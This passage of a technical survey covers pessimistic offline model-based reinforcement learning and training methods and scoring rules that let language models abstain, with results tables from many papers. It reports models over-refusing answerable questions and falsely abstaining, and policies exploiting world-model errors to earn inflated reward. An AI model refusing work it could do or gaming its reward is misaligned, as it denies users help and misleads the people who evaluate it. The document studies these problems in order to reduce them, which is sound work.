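The agent then learns its policy entirely inside this pessimistic model. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between –1 and 1, a penalty of 1 per step makes HALT worth –100, the lowest possible return. At the iron door, a planner that treats the key as unknown would push.

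The guarantee compares a policy's return in the pessimistic model, Ĵ(π), with its real return, J(π). With rewards between –R and R and κ = R,

Ĵ(π) ≤ J(π) + 2R/(1 – γ) · D₀ + 2γR/(1 – γ)² · α

Here α is the largest total variation distance allowed between the predicted and true outcomes of a known pair, and D₀ is the same distance for the starting states. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The inequality holds for every policy at once, so it holds for the one the planner selects. If α and D₀ are small, this removes most of the disappointment in the example of the 100 actions.

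A second result limits how much worse the learned policy can be than the best possible one. The shortfall is at most

ε + 4R/(1 – γ) · D₀ + 4γR/(1 – γ)² · α + 2R/(1 – γ) · E[γ^T]

where ε is the planner's own shortfall inside the pessimistic model and T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 73 if that happens at step 100, and 1.3 if it happens at step 500. If the best policy never leaves the known region, the term is zero. More data can shrink the terms with D₀ and α, but the last term shrinks only if the data reach the pairs that the best policy uses. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can improve on the last term by more than a logarithmic factor.

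The guarantee is loose. When returns range from –100 to 100 and γ = 0.99, an α of 0.1% adds 40 to the possible shortfall. The guarantee also assumes that rewards are known, although *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant that learns them. The most doubtful assumption is that someone can guarantee an error below α for every pair marked as known. Agreement between networks doesn't guarantee this, because four additive door models fitted to the same log would agree perfectly about the key and the iron door, and MOReL would treat the pair as known.

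MOReL worked well on simulated robots. It averaged a score of 64.4 on 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 54.9 for conservative Q-learning, and the returns MOReL predicted never substantially exceeded the real ones. Its performance still depended on the data's coverage. A simulated four-legged robot earned 3,663 points after training on data from a partly trained policy, but 1,001 with the same amount of data from a random policy.

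### A graded penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, published at about the same time, subtract a penalty from the reward where MOReL ends the episode:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) – λ · u(s, a)

If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, the penalized return is a lower bound on the real return. Yu and colleagues note that the penalty may have an advantage over a hard threshold, because it lets the agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

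But the choice now depends on the size of the penalty. The key's predicted advantage over a push at the iron door is 8.8 percentage points, so a planner whose goal is to open the door avoids the key only if the key's penalty, λu, exceeds the push's by more than that amount. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports that when λ was 0.5 or less, policies for a four-legged robot earned high rewards in the world model by exploiting its errors. With λ at 1.0, the reward rose steadily while uncertainty stayed under control, and this progress matched the final evaluation.

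The quantity u can also measure the wrong thing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says u is typically the disagreement between models, which reflects missing knowledge. But according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the original MOPO used the largest spread that any single model predicted for the outcome. For an outcome with probability p, that spread (as a variance) is p(1 – p), which is 0.25 for pushing the wooden door and 0.012 for using the key on the iron door. The penalty would then be about 20 times larger for the push, a well-recorded coin flip, than for the key, which nobody has tried on the iron door. This matters less for simulated robots, whose movements contain little real randomness.

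### Another explanation for why penalties help

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such penalties work by countering errors in the model. They replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which has no errors, so the penalties were zero. By the usual account, the agent should then do at least as well as before, but on most datasets it did much worse. The table compares MOBILE, a leading method with a penalty, with their own method, RAVL.

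| D4RL dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the length of the simulations. Engineers run the model for only a few steps from each recorded state, to stop errors from building up. The agent meanwhile learns a value Q for each state and action by repeating the update

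Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action its policy would take there. Suppose every simulation starts in front of a door and lasts one step. The room behind the door then appears only as s′. The agent uses its value to update others but never acts from the room, so nothing corrects that value. If it happens to be too high, the agent learns to head for the room, and the error spreads to every state on the way. Sims and colleagues call states that a simulation can reach only in its last step edge-of-reach states.

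In a simple test environment, correcting the values of 0.4% of the states solved the problem. On D4RL, the values grew so large that they would have required rewards of about 100 million per step, but the rewards the agent received stayed below 10. This is strong evidence that false rewards from the model did not cause this growth. RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate for s′. This is again pessimism, but about values rather than the model.

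On this account, the older penalties helped partly by accident, because uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. Sims and colleagues caution that learned models are highly accurate on these benchmarks, so model error may matter more elsewhere. Their mechanism also requires a value function trained on short simulations. MOReL's experiments used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly, so the explanation may not fully apply to them.

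### Pessimism in newer world models

Recent work has extended these ideas to diffusion models. *Reinforcement Learning* proposes a pessimistic method that uses a diffusion world model to predict whole trajectories. It describes training an ensemble of such models as computationally daunting and instead reduces the reward at each step using a less compute-intensive measure of uncertainty, similar to MOReL's.

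*Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) tests a diffusion world model for recommender systems, where the "action" is an item to show a user. With one penalty for uncertainty and another to encourage variety, the model achieved a higher cumulative reward than existing methods on every dataset tested, although the diffusion model itself helped less on one of them, KuaiRand. The overall comparison doesn't show how much the uncertainty penalty contributed.

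HALT also reappears in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which ends a simulation when it enters a region marked as unreliable and shows that this is equivalent to planning with a MOReL-style absorbing state. That state has a reward of zero instead of a large penalty, so the method is less pessimistic. If ordinary rewards are negative, stopping could even score higher than continuing.

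One can also argue for dropping the penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) interprets the penalty as planning against the worst dynamics within a limited distance of the learned ones, and pursues long simulations without it. Older results with the Trajectory Transformer make this approach plausible because that model also had no explicit penalty, though it stayed close to recorded actions by other means.

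### What pessimism costs

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly sampled regions even if their true value is high. For example, if the iron door had a keyhole and the key worked 98.8% of the time, a pessimistic agent with little data on the key would go on pushing and fail one time in ten.

Pessimism about unfamiliar actions can do more harm than good. In the example of the 100 actions, all had the same true value, so a planner could gain nothing by choosing among them. Suppose instead that their true values vary with a standard deviation of 1, the same as for the prediction errors. The planner now picks an action with an average predicted value of 3.5 and an average true value of 1.8. This is less than predicted, but much better than staying with a familiar action worth 0. If the familiar action were worth 2, staying with it would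 be slightly better. Pessimism is therefore most useful when the familiar actions are already good, when the model's predictions are poor, or when a mistake could break the robot.

How an agent should treat uncertain actions also depends on whether it can collect more data. An offline agent cannot, so it has no reason to try an action just to learn what happens. An agent that can try things has reason to give uncertain actions a bonus instead of a penalty. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes this as the standard strategy in that setting. If such an agent followed MOReL's rule, it would never test the key, and the gap in its data would remain.

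HALT also merges unobserved and undefined pairs, so such an agent could not tell from it whether the key is worth trying.

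## Training objectives that make room for refusal

Maximum-likelihood training keeps lowering the probability of an output that never occurs in the data. MOReL avoided this by adding its HALT state outside the learned networks. Engineers can also change the training data or the loss so that the network itself learns when to use such an output.

### Recording failed attempts

The simplest change is to add examples labeled "undefined" to the training data and keep the same loss. Suppose some people had tried the key on the iron door, and the log records the outcome of each attempt as "undefined". Each of these records raises the logit of "undefined". If all four pairs are equally common, one gradient step on the additive door model raises the probability of "undefined" for the key and the iron door from 33% to 39%. Without these records, it fell to 26%. Further training brings it close to 100%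 for this pair and close to zero for the other three.

The new records help much less with a steel door that has no keyhole and that people have only pushed. The model could apply what it learned to this door only if its input contained something both doors share, such as a picture of the blank metal.

Software logs are a convenient source of failure examples, because programs return error messages for commands they reject. In *EnvSimBench*, adding such examples to the training data greatly improved a small simulator model's replies to commands that failed or changed nothing.

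The number of failures a model needs depends on how close they lie to the boundary between possible and impossible. Suppose a key fits a slot if it is thinner than some unknown limit between 0 and 10 millimetres. Successes alone never rule out a higher limit. If people try n keys of random thickness and record every result, the gap between the thickest key that fitted and the thinnest that didn't averages about 2/(n + 1) of the range, or 2% after 100 attempts. Someone who always tries the thickness in the middle of the remaining gap needs seven attempts to narrow it to below 1% of the range. Finding a boundary that depends on many variables generally takes far more attempts.

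In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found a similar advantage for near misses in language models. They used ordinary maximum likelihood to finetune one copy of Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, Hamdan and Yuret picked the option with the largest difference between the two copies' log-likelihoods.

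The original model scored 60%, and finetuning on 6,615 correct answers raised its score to 66%. Adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of that gain came between 64 and 256 wrong answers. Plausible wrong answers to the same question helped most, but even answers from an unrelated test brought the score to about 70%.

A few hundred wrong answers cannot contain the facts needed for the test questions, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge. The door model has no such prior knowledge, so these numbers are probably too high for a model that learns only from its log. The method also cannot easily generate text, and part of the gain could come from learning how test writers phrase wrong options.

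### Robot world models that expect success

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested recorded failures on robot world models that other groups had trained. One model, Cosmos Policy, predicts a robot's next actions, the resulting images and a value for how well the task will go. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and altered the actions from some point on, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early. They ran every altered sequence in the simulator to see whether it failed. Then they finetuned the model on the results with its original loss.

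Before finetuning, the model barely distinguished failing sequences from successful ones. It gave about 80% of failing sequences a value above 0.5, the threshold for predicting success. After finetuning on 242 failures and 580 altered sequences that still succeeded, this share fell to between 30% and 43% in four separate training runs.

A model could achieve the same drop by predicting failure more often for everything. The table therefore uses two more measures to compare the main run with a model finetuned for just as long on the original data. "Ranking" is the probability that a successful sequence gets a higher value than a failing one, so 0.5 is chance. False alarms are successful sequences that the model rates as failures.

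| Test tasks | Ranking, original data | Ranking, with new data | False alarms, original data | False alarms, with new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (source of the new data) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 31% | 38% |
| Spatial | 0.52 | 0.63 | 36% | 35% |
| Object | 0.47 | 0.59 | 57% | 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 99% | 99% |

The model got better at distinguishing success from failure on the tasks that supplied the new data, and somewhat better on two other groups of tasks. On LIBERO-10, it predicted failure for almost everything both before and after training on the new data. Even on the Goal tasks, most of the test demonstrations also appeared in the original training data, so the test situations were not wholly new.

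The kind of failure also mattered. The average gap between the values of successful and failing actions was 0.124 with 140 failures made by altering demonstrations, but 0.014 with 140 failures from the robot's own attempts. This result supports Hansen and Wang's case for better-chosen data, but it also shows that adding failures of the wrong kind is not enough.

Xu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A model can ignore the action if the data contain only one action for each situation, as with pushes on the iron door. But if the data contain pairs of records with the same situation, different actions and opposite outcomes, a model that ignores the action has to make the same prediction for both. Its best prediction is 50%, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per record. A model that uses the action can bring this loss close to zero. The two sets of failures also differed in type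 and timing, so shared situations may not be the whole reason.

A video model predicted a future that looked like success for 27 of 30 failed attempts by a real robot arm to move a cup. Two models finetuned on failures did so for 10 and 12 of the 30.

Training a network to predict failures can make a robot worse at its job if the same network also chooses the robot's actions. The likelihood of a failed attempt includes the likelihood of the actions that caused it, so maximizing it teaches the network to imitate those actions. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, one version of the training cut successful drawer openings from 28 of 30 to 17. Leaving the actions in failed attempts out of the loss raised this only to 20. Better failure prediction did not clearly improve control in any of the tests.

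*WorldGuide* (2026) collects failures from two sources that suit different parts of the boundary. Random disturbances in a simulator produce coarse errors, such as knocked-over objects, while unfinished versions of the robot's policy produce subtler ones, such as letting go slightly too soon.

Some world models can predict failures even when finetuned only on successful demonstrations. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows rollouts from one such model in which the robot stops short of its target or drifts away after contact. These illustrations give no error rate, but they fit the earlier finding that training data determine only part of what a network predicts.

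### A token for not knowing

A language model's training text has no error messages for gaps in the model's own knowledge. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, used the model's mistakes as a substitute. They added a token, [IDK], to the vocabulary and changed the target whenever the model's most likely token was wrong. If g is the token that actually came next, the loss becomes

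L = –(1 – λ) ln q(g) – λ ln q([IDK])

The share of the target that moves to [IDK] is

λ = Π · (1 – q(g) / max_k q(k))

where Π is a cap, which they set to one half. Suppose the model continues "Paris is the capital of" with 60% on "Germany" and 20% on "France". Then λ is ½ · (1 – 20/60), or 1/6 × 2 = 33%, and the new target is 67% "France" and 33% [IDK]. With λ held fixed, the derivative for the [IDK] logit is q([IDK]) – λ, so the update raises the token's probability whenever it is below 33%.

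If the model's top choice is right, λ is zero and the loss gains a penalty of –ln(1 – q([IDK])). The penalty doubles the usual downward push on the [IDK] token.

Because of the cap, [IDK]'s share of the target never exceeds the true token's on any single record, but [IDK] can still become the model's most likely output. Suppose λ is 40% for every person whose birthday the model cannot predict. That 40% always goes to [IDK], while the other 60% goes to each person's own birthday, which averages about 0.16% per date across people.

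The rule measures how badly the top guess failed, which is only loosely related to missing knowledge. If a door model has learned the recorded rates exactly, it gives both outcomes of pushing the wooden door a probability of 50%, so λ is always zero. For pushes on the iron door, λ is 44% in the one case in ten where the door stays shut, or 4.4% on average. The model would learn to give [IDK] a little probability for the iron door, which it can predict well, and none for the wooden door, which it can't. Whether [IDK] becomes likely for the key and the iron door still depends on the terms that pair shares with others.

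Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with this loss on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, then tested how well it completed factual sentences. In the table, precision is the share of the answers given that are correct, and recall is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The comparison method, semantic entropy, samples several answers from the unchanged model and accepts one only if most of them agree in meaning.

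| Test | Original model, both measures | [IDK], precision | [IDK], recall | Semantic entropy, precision | Semantic entropy, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 71.2% | 88.5% | 65.5% | 88.0% | 65.4% |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 72.5% | 52.0% | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 78.1% | 20.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |

On TriviaQA, the model became much more precise without losing any correct answers overall. On PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects, it answered only about a quarter of the questions and lost 42% of its correct answers. Semantic entropy did nearly as well on T-REx without training, but it needs several samples for every question.

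The training can also fail. Without the cap and the penalty, the model learned to predict [IDK] almost everywhere. In the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, the new token's initial probability was so low that the computer rounded it to zero. The loss became enormous, and the predictions collapsed towards a uniform distribution. [IDK] was also so likely to appear in longer texts that Cohen and colleagues had to ignore it when they tested summaries.

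A successor from 2025, SEAL, uses a similar token called [REJ]. According to *PRISM* (2026), SEAL adds a loss term that discourages abstention when a correct prediction is feasible. During generation, it also uses the probability of [REJ] at each step to steer away from risky continuations.

### Finetuning on what the model gets wrong

Refusal-aware finetuning trains a model to express refusal in ordinary words. In *R-Tuning*, the original method, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first had a model answer every question in a training set. They kept the correct answer to every question as the target and added "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. The loss was ordinary cross-entropy on the answer and the added phrase. Later versions often replace the answer with "I don't know".

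The method trains the model to refuse questions it got wrong. This matters because refusals placed at random would leave the lower bound on hallucination largely unchanged. The method directly affects only the training questions. The model refuses an unseen question if that question's internal representation resembles those of questions the model got wrong.

This method worked well at first. Zhang and colleagues measured how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On MMLU questions from familiar subjects, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA scored 68.9 with the method and 51.9 with ordinary finetuning. Results on unfamiliar subjects were mixed, but the researchers concluded from tests on several datasets that refusal is a general skill that carries over to new tasks.

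Later work found that the models also refused questions they could have answered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an experiment in which such finetuning cut the share of correct answers on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%. They give two causes. First, many questions with opposite targets are nearly indistinguishable to the network, so it refuses them all at about the group's average rate. Second, the model's knowledge changes during finetuning. After a round of training on questions it already knew, the model improved on 69% of the questions it had mostly been getting wrong, so a fixed "I don't know" target would teach it to refuse questions it had become better at answering.

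Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the problem in *GRAIT* by choosing and weighting the refusal examples. They gave more weight to examples whose gradients encourage refusals of unknown questions more than of known ones. The table shows their results with Llama 3 8B. They trained the model on TriviaQA and used Natural Questions as the new domain. Answers that are neither correct nor wrong are refusals.

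| Method | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, wrong | Natural Questions, correct | Natural Questions, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.2% | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| Original model, prompt invites "I don't know" | 53.9% | 20.8% | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| R-Tuning | 56.6% | 28.3% | 25.1% | 74.9% |
| GRAIT | 55.3% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 38.8% |

On Natural Questions, the model trained with R-Tuning never refused and made more mistakes than the original model. GRAIT refused often in both domains, but on Natural Questions a sentence in the prompt gave the same error rate with many more correct answers. Refusals explain only part of the loss of correct answers, since ordinary finetuning on TriviaQA also cut correct answers on Natural Questions to 21.0%. Transfer between two multiple-choice tests was better. Zhu and colleagues say their method reduces over-refusal but cannot eliminate it.

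A model may also learn to associate refusal with a feature of the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without this instruction at test time, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports the opposite error, with models abstaining on 34.5% of answerable items. Instruction tuning raised both false abstention and accuracy. The paper suggests that models learn to treat an "Unknown" option as acceptable whenever a question needs some reasoning.

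Later finetuning on other material can erode a learned refusal, as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. *SEAT* (2025) tries to prevent this when engineers teach a model new facts. It limits how far the model's internal representations drift and how far the new knowledge spills over to other subjects. Human judges rated more than 95% of the model's responses to unverifiable questions as proper admissions of ignorance, and in a separate check the model still recalled 99% of the facts.

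Even when refusal training succeeds, it builds a single refusal rate into the model. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for training a model to answer well and using a separate confidence estimate to decide when to refuse, with a threshold that users can change. In the paper's preliminary tests, one form of abstention training outperformed a threshold on the model without that training, but the paper attributes the advantage to better answers rather than better abstention. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a separate selector that decides whether to show an answer also beat a calibrated confidence filter on TriviaQA, though the paper does not take this as evidence of reliable abstention on other datasets.

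### Losses that penalise or discount outcomes

Other changes to the loss target wrong outcomes directly. Unlikelihood training, which researchers introduced in 2019 mainly to stop models from producing dull, repetitive text, adds a penalty for an unwanted output y⁻:

–ln(1 – q(y⁻|c))

The derivative for the logit of y⁻ is its own probability, so the update lowers that logit. It also raises every other logit k in proportion to q_k. Suppose that, in the example of the key and the iron door, the model gives 98.8% to "opens", almost 1.2% to "stays shut" and 0.001% to "undefined". Penalising "opens" then raises the logit of "stays shut", which is also wrong, about 1,200 times as much as that of "undefined".

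Penalising both real outcomes together solves this. The penalty is then –ln(1 – q(opens) – q(stays shut)), which equals –ln q(undefined), the loss for a record whose outcome is "undefined". Unlikelihood training thus needs the same information as a log that includes failures, because someone has to know which pair is impossible.

Penalising text can also teach a model something unintended about that text. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) showed a small language model certain passwords only in examples that discouraged it from writing them. The model later guessed those passwords 13% more often than chance.

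Loss truncation drops the records with the highest loss, on the assumption that many are mistakes. This can help if the data contain false statements or typing errors, but a rare event that really happened can also have a high loss. In the original door log, the highest-loss records are the 6.7% in which a push failed to open the iron door or the key failed to open the wooden door. Without these records, pushing the iron door and using the key on the wooden door both appear to work every time, and the additive model's prediction for the key and the iron door rises from 98.8% towards 100%.

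The total variation distance avoids the infinite losses of cross-entropy without dropping records. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_y |p(y) – q(y)|

For pushes on the iron door, the model that gave 1% to a melting door has a distance of 0.01 from the truth, and the model that gave 100% to "opens" has a distance of 0.10. The first model's reverse KL and the second model's forward KL are both infinite.

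In practice, the true distribution p is unknown, and the log offers only single outcomes. The distance between the model and a single recorded outcome t is 1 – q_t. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by q_t, so records that surprise the model have little effect. The average of this loss is lowest when the model puts everything on the most common outcome, which turns a 90% door into a 100% door. One compromise multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by

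q_t / (γ + (1 – γ) q_t)

With γ = 0, this objective is maximum likelihood, and with γ = 1, it is the single-outcome version of total variation. Values in between give less weight, but not zero weight, to records to which the model assigns low probability.

These discounts sharpen predictions for contexts in the log. They affect predictions for unseen pairs only through shared parameters, and truncation can make those predictions worse. The logit of "undefined" still falls, but more slowly.

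### Invented inputs labelled "unknown"

To give unseen pairs a gradient of their own, engineers can invent inputs and train the model to be uncertain about them. Researchers call this outlier exposure. The loss becomes

L = L_data + β · L_invented

where β sets the weight of the invented inputs. The target for those inputs can be a flat distribution over the K ordinary outcomes, in which case the derivative for each logit is q_k – 1/K. For the key and the iron door, this pulls the prediction to 50% "opens" and 50% "stays shut". That is safer than 98.8%, but it is also the correct prediction for pushing the wooden door. A separate "unknown" output avoids the ambiguity.

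Suppose a pair makes up a share w of the log and a share v of the invented inputs. If the model can treat every pair separately, the loss is lowest when the probability of "unknown" is

βv / (w + βv)

With β = 0.1 and invented inputs spread evenly over the four door pairs, the probability of "unknown" is 7% for each recorded pair and 100% for the key and the iron door, so the model has learned to estimate how well the data cover each pair. As with HALT, "unknown" covers both unobserved and undefined pairs.

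When inputs pair images with motor commands, there are too many possible pairs for invented inputs to cover. If the invented inputs are mostly random noise, a network can learn to recognise noise and still be confident about a realistic door without a keyhole. If they are close to the data, many will be ordinary actions that are missing from the data, and the model will learn to reject them.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows the second danger, although they trained their model to recognise failure rather than ignorance. They labelled all 822 altered action sequences as failures, even though 580 had succeeded in the simulator. The model trained on these labels mistook 10% of the failures in its own training data for successes, compared with 17% for a model trained on simulator-verified labels. On new failures, however, its error rate was 58%, compared with 30% for the other model.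 It had also learned to give low values to actions that worked.

Choosing the inputs remains a problem even when the labels are verified. Xu and colleagues left one type of alteration out of training at a time and tested the model on failures of that type. In one test set, training on the other types cut the share of early releases that the model misclassified as successes from 52% to 23%. The share stayed at 58% for shaky contact with an object and rose from 58% to 70% for a tilted wrist.

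## Rewards and scoring rules that price a wrong answer

A scoring rule requires only a grader, whereas refusal-aware finetuning and outlier exposure require a target for every training input. The model answers or declines, and the grader gives points for a correct answer, a wrong answer or a refusal. These points determine when refusing has a higher expected score than answering. Engineers use such rules to compare finished models and, in reinforcement learning, to train them.

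### When an answer is worth the risk

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average. A random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing beats declining even for a model with no information. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing scores better whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one plausible answer always has some chance of being right.

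Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. An answer is worth

p – L(1 – p)

on average, which is more than zero only if

p > t = L/(1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds (t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 – 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. The penalty for a given threshold t is L = t/(1 – t), which is 3 when t is 0.75. Kalai and colleagues misprinted this penalty as 2 in their 2025 preprint. A grader can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving t points for declining and none for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from every score and then dividing by 1 – t converts this rule into the first one.

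Answering and declining have the same expected score when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the odds of being right. For a random birthday the odds are 1 to 364, so even a penalty of 1/100 of a point makes declining the better choice. The additive door model gives odds of 81 to 1 that a key opens the iron door, so it should answer unless the penalty exceeds 81 points. The rule applies to the model's confidence whether or not that confidence is justified.

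### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten evaluations from influential leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for declining to answer. On SWE-bench, a programming test, giving up scores the same as submitting a broken patch. The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user requests out of 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations, so a made-up answer can still outscore "I don't know".

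Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also reports how far models' stated confidence is from their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gave 20.6% correct answers and 76.8% wrong ones. GPT-5-mini gave 16.0% correct answers and 20.8% wrong ones, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini is less accurate, but if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it would score about –5 points per 100 questions, compared with about –56 for o4-mini.

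### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring rule in the question itself so that a model can adjust to the penalty for a wrong answer. To maximize its expected score under the rule "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive –1", the model should decline when its chance of being correct is below 50%, but it should guess if only correct answers count. Evaluators can then test whether the model declines more often when the same questions carry larger penalties.

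The test used SimpleQA, four models and a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice, then checks whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines to answer. Each cell below shows the average score per question without this check, then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
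|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score in the first column, which shows ordinary accuracy, so a developer who cares about leaderboards has a reason not to use it. When the scoring rule is stated, the check improves every model's score at every penalty tested.

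The penalty in the second column already favours the check, even though the models weren't told about it, so the table doesn't show that stating the rule is always necessary. The third column uses a different procedure. Its instructions forbid declining, so the model picks the better of its two answers, and the gain comes from a second attempt rather than from abstention.

The rubric had its clearest effect on the models without the check. When told about the penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to make its best guess. The models respond to stated stakes, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

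The rubric also changed the comparison between the two smaller models. Declining to answer had lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy. When the question said that only correct answers count, the model almost stopped declining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

### Why a reward can raise the probability of refusal

In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a grader rewards them, and training makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. For a single choice among outputs with probabilities q_k and rewards r_k, the average reward is

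J = Σ_k q_k r_k

and its derivative with respect to the logit of output k is

q_k (r_k – J)

Maximum likelihood training always lowers the logit of an output that never occurs in the data. Training on a reward raises the logit of a refusal whenever refusing gets a higher reward than the model's current average, even if no record contains a refusal.

Suppose a model has no information about a birthday, declines to answer 10% of the time and otherwise names a random date. If a correct date earns 1 point, a wrong one –1 and declining 0, the model's average reward is about –0.9. The derivative of that average with respect to the refusal's logit is about 0.1 × 0.9, or +0.09.

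The derivative is proportional to q_k, so it nearly vanishes if the model almost never refuses. Training estimates the derivative from sampled outputs, and a refusal that is never sampled receives no reward. If a refusal has a probability of one in a million, eight answers to each of 100,000 questions would contain fewer than one refusal on average. A reward alone is therefore unlikely to make a model produce an "undefined" token that likelihood training has suppressed. Engineers first have to make refusals common enough to sample, through finetuning examples or a prompt that invites them.

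A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question and computes an advantage for each one:

A_i = (r_i – mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training with group-normalized advantages makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If seven of eight answers are wrong and one is a refusal, a reward of –1 for each wrong answer and 0 for the refusal gives the refusal an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer –0.38. If the refusal is graded as wrong too, all eight rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. The same happens when all eight answers are wrong and none is a refusal, even if a refusal would have earned a higher reward.

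### Three-valued rewards in practice

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained language models with GRPO and the reward

r = +1 if correct, 0 if the model declines, –1 if wrong

A group's mean reward is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. A refusal therefore has a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which reproduces the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1.

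The training used CRAG, a set of factual questions, and the tests used CRAG and three other sets. The table shows averages across all four sets for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, answering without access to documents.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Finetuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
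| Reinforcement learning, refusals count as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The three-valued reward removed more than half of the wrong answers with almost no loss of correct ones. R-Tuning, which finetunes on the questions a model gets wrong, produced about as many refusals but far fewer correct answers, so the reward taught the model to choose better which questions to refuse. With Qwen2.5 7B, correct answers fell further, from 22.7% to 18.6%, while wrong ones fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

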